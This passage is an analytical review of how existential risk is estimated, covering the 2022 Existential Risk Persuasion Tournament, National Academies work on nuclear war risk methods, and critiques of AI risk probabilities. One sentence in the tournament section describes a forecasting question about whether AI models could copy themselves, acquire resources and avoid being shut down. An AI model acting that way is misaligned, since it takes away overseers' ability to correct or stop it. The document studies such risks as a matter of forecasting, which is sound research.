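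In a letter announcing the reply, Baum treated existential and global catastrophe as roughly synonymous. In a review summarised on GCRI's website, he criticised the philosopher Toby Ord for emphasising only the most extreme catastrophes in his book *The Precipice* and for believing strongly in the resilience of civilisation. The first criticism is partly about values, while the second is about facts.

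The distinction affects how analysts should handle an uncertain threshold. In the earlier example, averaging the results for 1 billion and 6 billion deaths makes sense if analysts are unsure how many survivors it would take to rebuild civilisation. Suppose instead that two people agree about the consequences of the war, but only one considers a temporary collapse an existential catastrophe. More research won't resolve their disagreement, and the average of 0.05% a year represents neither person's view. Analysts should report both results, 0.1% and zero, with the definition behind each.

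Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that researchers could easily improve both. Their review has some evidence for this. The Good Judgement Project took four years to assemble its elite forecasting team, but one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts. Many authors had also not explained their reasoning or stated their uncertainty, which would have been easy to do.

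The review and Baum can both be right about cost. Baum's trade-off applies most clearly to researchers who already use their chosen method well, and the review suggests that many did not. Those who did not can make cheap improvements before they have to consider a more expensive method. It is still unclear how much these improvements would help, because explaining a guess clearly makes it easier to criticise but not necessarily more accurate.

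Their other point was that the appropriate kind of claim depends on the context. In the 2020 review, for example, they accept that there may be a case for simplifying public statements, but not work meant for other researchers. Baum would agree that the purpose matters, but he puts more weight on whether the analysis will support a real decision. Beard and colleagues also value estimates made for scientific purposes, and they write in the review that setting priorities and weighing one risk against another require quantification. Baum thinks these tasks often require it, but that a description of the risks is sometimes enough.

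## Structured forecasting of existential risk and how it scored, 2022 to 2025

Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured elicitation far more often, but in 2020 they could find only loose examples of it in this field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, tried it on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the economist who ran the tournament with Philip Tetlock and others. Before the tournament, Karger had found little more than individual reports and a survey filled in quickly at a conference, which sounds like Sandberg and Bostrom's.

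### Four rounds of forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, 89 were superforecasters like those in Tetlock's earlier project. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The experts were volunteers, not a representative sample. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quotes the full report as saying that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Other selection effects may have worked in the opposite direction. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have been too busy to join. Three superforecasters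 declined because they didn't think the risks were serious, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

The forecasts went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their answers.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
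4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make further changes.

Participants had to give reasons for their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The procedure resembles the Delphi technique, except that participants argued with one another directly and had no facilitator. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

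The organisers also spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Neither definition separately identifies a permanent collapse that leaves more than 5,000 survivors, so the extinction figures cover fewer outcomes than estimates of existential catastrophe.

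### What the two groups predicted

These median forecasts for 2100 come from the announcement, Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results and Karger's interview. The expert figures in the AI and nuclear war rows come only from specialists in each hazard, about 30 people for AI and 10 for nuclear war.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
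| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which records exist. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't simply inclined to give higher estimates for everything.

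The severity threshold accounts for part of the disagreement. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is 11% of their estimate for catastrophe, while the experts' is 30%. In Baum's terms, the experts put P1, here the chance of a catastrophe, about twice as high as the superforecasters did, and P2, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, nearly three times as high. For AI, the two groups disagree mostly about P1, which the experts put 5.6 times as high, compared with 1.4 times for P2. These ratios are rough because they come from medians, and they may not match any one person's views.

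The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, but the equivalent gap in the 2008 survey was much smaller. The pathogen forecasts also did not go through the four stages. The Institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about them in a separate survey afterwards, and nobody debated the answers.

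### Little persuasion

Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

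Persuasion may not explain even this change. News about AI during those months could have influenced the experts. The usual test of statistical significance also assumes that people answer independently, which teammates do not. According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. A group's median can fall without anyone changing their mind if the people who leave gave the highest estimates. Karger considered the dropouts a serious problem for measuring changes of opinion, but not for the final figures.

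The debates varied in quality. In one, an expert relied on the estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the two made no further progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised a forecast. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow replies and hasty notes from teammates they knew only by username.

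More time alone doesn't seem to produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand one another's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute, but they expected the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

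One such question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a positive finding would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%. But they gave this only a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of disasters that included AI killing half of humanity. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

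### Scoring what nobody can check

For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the Institute set money aside to reward accuracy. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes as the standard measure in forecasting tournaments, is a rule of this kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance. If she reports a probability r, her expected score is:

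0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r²

This comes to 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.10 if she reports zero and 0.13 if she reports 30%. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

The rule does not help with extinction by 2100, because rewards fail there for the same reasons as in prediction markets. Humanity's survival would also be only weak evidence of who was right. The superforecasters estimated a 99% chance of survival and the experts 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05.

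Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Participants in the tournament gave their own long-run forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but according to Karger, the reward for accuracy applied only to the predictions of other people's answers.

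Karger and colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third received no reward, a third were rewarded for accuracy, and a third were rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and better than the unrewarded group. The method works only if the forecasters being predicted are themselves accurate, and nobody knows whether they are accurate about extinction. It also doesn't reward participants for being right when those forecasters are wrong.

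In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters predicted others' answers better than experts did overall because they were better at predicting one another, but they were no better at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may predict one another well because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

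### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

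Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change formula, but not the trend formula.

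Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. This table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
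| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier score would be 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible score and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. This difference of 0.12 becomes 0.003 when averaged over 38 questions, so groups can look equally accurate overall even when one did clearly better on an important subject.

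The ratios measure how strongly each outcome favours the experts' view of AI. Multiplying them gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. These outcomes all reflect the same general progress in AI, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that. It also concerns what AI can do rather than whether AI will kill everyone.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. In all these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less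 accurate on climate technology.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected this because the people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so their scores would be similar too. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

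### Numbers without expertise

The wording of a question can change people's estimates more than arguments do. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely extinction was by 2100. Their median estimates were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The Institute then showed them the known probabilities of eight to ten events, some of them very unlikely, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. When the Institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

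Comparisons of this kind can also make estimates more accurate. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But nobody can look up the true figure for extinction. As of the 2024 interview, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee commenting on the announcement expected a smaller effect on them, because they have more settled views or more practice with probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would lower the experts' 3% estimate for AI to 0.005%.

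Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, had warned about the underlying problem in 2014. His slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, partly based on the paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, point out that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. Morgan is most doubtful about predictions of outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave, for which there are no well-tested models. Nuclear war and the long-run effects of AI are both such outcomes. He prefers to show the range of experts' answers instead of combining them, because a combined figure may represent nobody's view when experts understand the subject in very different ways.

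The tournament therefore only partly supports the High/Medium rating that Beard and colleagues gave structured elicitation for rigour. It drew on varied expertise, recorded people's reasons and showed that combining forecasts improves them, at least on short-run questions. But the procedure did not require people to derive their numbers from their reasons, and people who had read the same arguments still gave very different final forecasts. The forecasts also stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and adding new evidence would mean asking everyone again. For a hazard like AI, a Medium rating seems fairer. The reviewers' Low rating for accessibility looks right, given how many experts dropped out. Because the discussions had changed so little, Karger chose a survey for a later study of nuclear risk.

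Morgan still sees a use for careful elicitation when a decision can't wait for better science. Karger goes further, arguing that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, and that published numbers at least let them see where they disagree. He suggests checking whether a decision changes when one group's figure replaces the other's, as the results of Clancy's study did. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 0.1%, both medians justify it, but if the threshold is 1%, only the experts' median does. The scores so far give no good reason to prefer either group.

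## Reviews of nuclear, general and AI risk estimates since 2021

In 2008, Hellman proposed that several prestigious scientific and engineering bodies study how often nuclear deterrence was likely to fail. According to a 2021 book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, this proposal eventually led the US Congress to order a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

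Hellman had asked for a risk estimate, but the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews methods instead. The study committee explains that neither phase of its study includes a risk analysis. The report describes possible conflicts between nuclear-armed states without estimating the risk from each.

### Eleven methods and no total

The committee's main table gives the strengths and limitations of eleven methods. It doesn't grade or rank them, and only a few could produce a probability of nuclear war. This table sorts them by what they help an analyst find out:

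| What the analyst learns | Methods |
|---|---|
| How events could lead to an attack, and how likely that is | Probabilistic risk assessment, order-of-magnitude estimates, network models |
| What an adversary might do | Game theory, adversarial risk analysis, agent-based models, multi-attribute models |
| What the weapons could do, and whether striking first would pay | First-strike stability analysis, nuclear force exchange models, conventional force models, nuclear effects simulations |

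The list has little in common with the ten methods that Beard and colleagues rated. Expert elicitation, which accounts for several of their ten, isn't on it. The National Academies committee treats elicitation as a source of inputs for other methods, and often the only source available. This seems the better way to classify it. When experts fill in a fault tree, the result depends on both the tree and the experts, and rating the two as rivals can't show how good the combination is.

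Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial event, such as a missile warning, and trace what could follow. The hard part is finding all the initial events. The committee names seven classes of scenario for nuclear war: preventive, pre-emptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. Leaving out a class would underestimate the total probability, but adding up the probabilities of all seven would count some wars twice because the classes overlap. An accident can also mislead a government, for example.

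The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the public version of the second phase, says that a reliable analysis must cover, at least in principle, every route to the outcome. Hellman's calculation covered one route, through Cuba, and Barrett and colleagues' fault tree covered one kind of mistake by two countries.

The National Academies committee cites that fault tree as an example of qualitative analysis, although Barrett and colleagues used it to calculate a probability. But their range was so wide that a reader may well learn more from the diagram than from the result.

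The committee also heard from Hellman, who presented a way to bound the total risk directly. He starts with an upper bound of 1% a day, which is plainly too high because it would make the chance of getting through a year without a nuclear war less than 3%. His starting lower bound is one in a million a year, which he considers plainly too low. He then moves both bounds inward by a factor of ten at a time until he can no longer easily rule out the values between them. He again arrives at about 1% a year.

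The committee thought the method deserved further investigation but noted that nobody had tested it widely. Researchers can't test it on nuclear war, but they could ask people who don't know the record of some rare accident to put upper and lower limits on its frequency, then count how often the true figure falls within those limits. Bad results would be a reason to drop the method, though good results would not prove that it works for nuclear war.

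The committee concluded only that the relevance of the total to policy is "unclear", because the uncertainties are large and decision-makers differ in how much risk they will accept. James Scouras, who also sat on the committee, had reached a similar view of the methods in *Reflections*, the last chapter of the Johns Hopkins book. He considered case studies, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory, and found that none of them was sufficient alone.

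### Smaller questions

The National Academies committee was much more positive about narrower problems, such as how reliable a country's stockpile is or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit. In one example from its history of the subject, American designers must ensure that if a weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. Engineers can work on a requirement like that, but the committee observes that few assessments explored in detail how a weapons accident during a crisis might start a war. Similarly, military analysts assessed the capabilities of the missiles that NATO decided in 1979 to deploy in Europe, but the committee knew of no assessment of how such deployments changed the risk of nuclear war.

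The committee also suggests that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain. As a hypothetical example, if a port's radiation detectors missed 40% of smuggled nuclear devices and better ones missed 20%, the better detectors would halve the risk of a device getting through, however often smugglers tried. An analyst could therefore report the reduction in risk without knowing how often smugglers try.

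The value of the detectors depends on how often smugglers try to bring in a device, which is unknown. Each year, the new detectors would have a 0.2% chance of stopping a device that the old ones would have missed if smugglers try once a century, but only a 0.002% chance if they try once in ten thousand years. A price that is reasonable in the first case may be absurd in the second. Halving the risk also depends on smugglers not switching to another port, which is one reason to model adversaries. Relative risk is a sensible basis for choosing between two detectors, but not for dividing a government's money between detectors and missile warning systems.

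Dividing the subject into manageable questions can also make the overall risk harder to see. In the second phase, the National Academies committee found that federal agencies assess nuclear risks in ways that may suit their own needs but limit any wider view. Some later work has tried to cover both specific questions and the overall risk. Open Nuclear Network (2024), which describes its study as the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk, covered particular adversaries, routes to war and policies as well as the overall probability.

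The National Academies committee doesn't cite the earlier reviews of existential risk estimates by Tonn and Stiefel and by Rowe and Beard, or the 2020 review. Its reference list does include the paper by Barrett and colleagues, Cooke's work on expert judgement and a 1999 article on the Delphi technique. The committee partly repeated earlier work, since Rowe and Beard had already asked what an estimate is for and Baum had argued that many decisions don't need an estimate of the total risk.

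### Reviews that go hazard by hazard

The RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues covers six hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It discusses the likelihood, consequences and uncertainty of each, but doesn't combine them into a probability of extinction. Its broadest conclusion is that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade, which is compatible with estimates of the level of risk that differ a hundredfold.

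*Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed article from 2025 by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, is closer to the older reviews in subject. It asks what could kill everyone and how likely that is, but offers no total of its own. Where other researchers have published figures it often repeats them, and elsewhere it uses words:

| Hazard | Figure quoted | Verdict in words |
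|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Extinction: below 1 in 870,000 a year | Extremely low |
| Asteroid over 1 km across | Impact: 1 in 120,000 in the coming century | Some scholars think people would survive even a 10 km asteroid |
| Eruption as large as Toba, 74,000 years ago | One every 60,000 to 6 million years | Volcanologists doubt that one eruption could cause extinction |
| Natural pandemic | None for extinction | Very unlikely to be the main cause |
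| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 in the coming century | "Extremely low" according to other researchers, but not ruled out |
| Nuclear war | None for extinction | Unlikely to cause it directly |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 in the coming century | Controversial |

The figures in the middle column describe different events. The article comments on the evidence for each hazard but doesn't rate its quality on a common scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh says sound probabilities are hard to obtain because some catastrophes are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some would result from several interacting trends. He refers readers to Beard and colleagues for an analysis of methods, but doesn't apply their ratings to the figures he quotes.

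The row on engineered pandemics shows that a verbal verdict can hide large numerical differences. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk at 1 in 30, which most people would not call extremely low. James Fodor, a critic of the book, estimated 0.0002% over the coming century, nearly 17,000 times lower. Fodor was estimating extinction and Ord existential catastrophe, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap. Fodor also cautioned against taking his figures very seriously, since he offered them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

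The last row also has a problem with definitions. ÓhÉigeartaigh presents Ord's 1 in 10 as the likelihood of extinction from AI, though he warns early on that he may use "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably. In an interview quoted in the notes to Aird's (2020) database, Ord put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future at 20%, which together give 10%. Humanity could lose control of its future and still survive, so the risk of extinction alone should be lower.

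Ord's best-known estimate is his total, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Combining his separate estimates as if they were independent gives about 18%, which is close enough to one in six given how rounded the numbers are. Without AI the total would be about 9%, so roughly half of it depends on those two judgements. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in the total, and notes that it is similar to the 19% from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey. The similarity is weak support for Ord's total because the survey asked about extinction by 2100, and because Aird warns that many of the people who made these estimates had probably seen one another's.

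### Values, membership and the choice of hazards

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make the more fundamental criticism that the field's assumptions influence which catastrophes its members look for. They trace the field's most influential ideas to three beliefs: that enhanced or digital successors to humans could live much better lives, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now. They call this combination the techno-utopian approach and argue that few people share it.

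These beliefs can affect a probability estimate by changing what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 definition includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Two forecasters who agree completely about what will happen could therefore give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because only one of them regards that future as a catastrophe.

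The problem largely disappears if the question is only about extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept most people would want to avoid. They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from which futures are good. ÓhÉigeartaigh's article mostly does this, although the figures it takes from Ord use the wider definition.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's narrow membership. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich donors. Its members have therefore probably read the same papers and may share some blind spots, but this doesn't show whether their estimates are too high or too low. The 2022 tournament allows a rough comparison with outsiders. Its experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction.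 But they also knew more about the hazards, so the comparison can't separate the movement's influence from the effect of expertise.

Members of a narrow group don't necessarily agree either. Aird's database lists a 1% risk of existential catastrophe this century from William MacAskill, who is, like Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a leading advocate of longtermism. Ord's figure is about 17 times higher, for a slightly longer period. Shared values and reading clearly didn't lead them to the same estimate, though they may have more influence on which hazards get studied.

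Cremer and Kemp also think that researchers rank speculative hazards such as AI above well-studied ones such as climate change partly because there are fewer facts to rule out a scenario in which everyone dies. They would rather ask how much a process adds to overall risk, taking into account how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption near critical infrastructure could do far more damage than its size suggests.

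Better-studied hazards don't necessarily deserve a higher rank. The evidence on asteroids, for example, is excellent, and it shows that the risk is small. Ord also tried to estimate indirect effects. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is 17 times his estimate for nuclear war alone. He put the indirect contribution of climate change at 0.1 to 1 percentage point, compared with 0.1% for its direct risk. These guesses overlap with his other figures, so they can't simply be added to his total, but they support Cremer and Kemp's point that a ranking by direct risk leaves out a lot.

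They object that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers that is poor evidence about existential risk. This needs correcting, because in the interview Ord used experts' views to support only the 50% chance of creating an AI more intelligent than humanity. The 20% chance of losing control was his own judgement, so a better survey about when such AI will arrive would not make that estimate any less uncertain.

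### Three routes to a probability for AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability. An inductive estimate comes from the frequency of similar past events, as in car insurance. A deductive estimate comes from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. A subjective estimate is a forecaster's judgement. They argued that the first two are unavailable for extinction caused by AI, and that forecasters have no record of accuracy on such questions.

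Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* takes the inductive approach, collecting reference classes, or groups of comparable cases, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The difficulty is choosing the class, which data about past inventions cannot settle. If an event has never happened in N cases, a simple rule puts its chance in the next case at 1 ÷ (N + 2). This gives about 8% if the class is ten technologies that people seriously feared would end humanity, and 0.1% if it is a thousand important inventions.

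A deductive estimate would need a theory of how advanced AI systems behave that is as reliable as the theory of orbits. Ord multiplied probabilities, but his estimate is still subjective rather than deductive because each of those probabilities is subjective.

Subjective estimates of rare events are hard to test because such events provide so little feedback. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many independent disasters, and the true chance is 0.1%. A hundred questions without a disaster would not show that she was wrong, because there would be a 37% chance of that result if she were right. It would take about 300 questions without a disaster to reject her 1% estimate with the usual 95% confidence. None of those questions could be about extinction, so even a forecaster who did well on them might estimate extinction risk badly.

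Newer surveys have the same difficulty, even when they are large. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more, depending on how the question described the outcome. This is good evidence that many researchers are worried, but much weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is.

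The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is probably Ezra Karger's argument that policymakers already act on forecasts without stating them. A government that does nothing about AI is behaving as if the risk were too small to justify precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, which don't require a probability. But some precautions are expensive and worthwhile only if the risk is high. Officials who refuse to estimate the risk still have to judge whether it is high enough, and other people will find that judgement harder to criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however, that people who reject a forecaster's judgement have little reason to accept a policy based on the forecaster's estimate.

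### Second-hand figures

Few of these later reviews checked the estimates in the 2020 appendix, but other people copied them. Aird's database marks the entries taken from the appendix and records whether Aird had properly read each original source. In a copy last updated in May 2020, 32 estimates of existential catastrophe come from the appendix. Aird had properly read the sources for ten of them (nine from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey and one from the 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues) but not for the other 22. He asked readers to point out mistakes.

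The database contains some errors. It gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, a hundredth of the 0.01% they published. Their figure for pandemics is 0.0001%, so someone may have copied the wrong line. The database also puts the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for pandemic risk at 8 × 10^-5 a year, a hundred times the 8 × 10^-7 that their inputs give. Aird guessed that this estimate concerned natural pandemics, but it began with laboratory accidents. The errors may have started in the appendix or in the database, but checking the original papers would have exposed them either way.

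The same copy has extra columns, perhaps added by a later user, that convert eight estimates of total risk to a common period and average them. The mean is 18% a century. It includes Rees's odds for civilisation and Simpson's estimate for global catastrophe, neither of which estimates extinction. Without those two, the mean falls to 13%, but the remaining estimates still mix extinction with existential catastrophe.

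*Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, draws heavily on the database. A data file called *xrisk questions*, made for the forecast search engine Metaforecast, turns the database's entries into yes-or-no forecasts. Ord's rough 10% for AI becomes a 10% probability of "yes" and 90% of "no". The format allows only one probability, but Ord had said that his numbers were meant to show only the right order of magnitude, so his 10% could stand for anything from about 3% to 30%.
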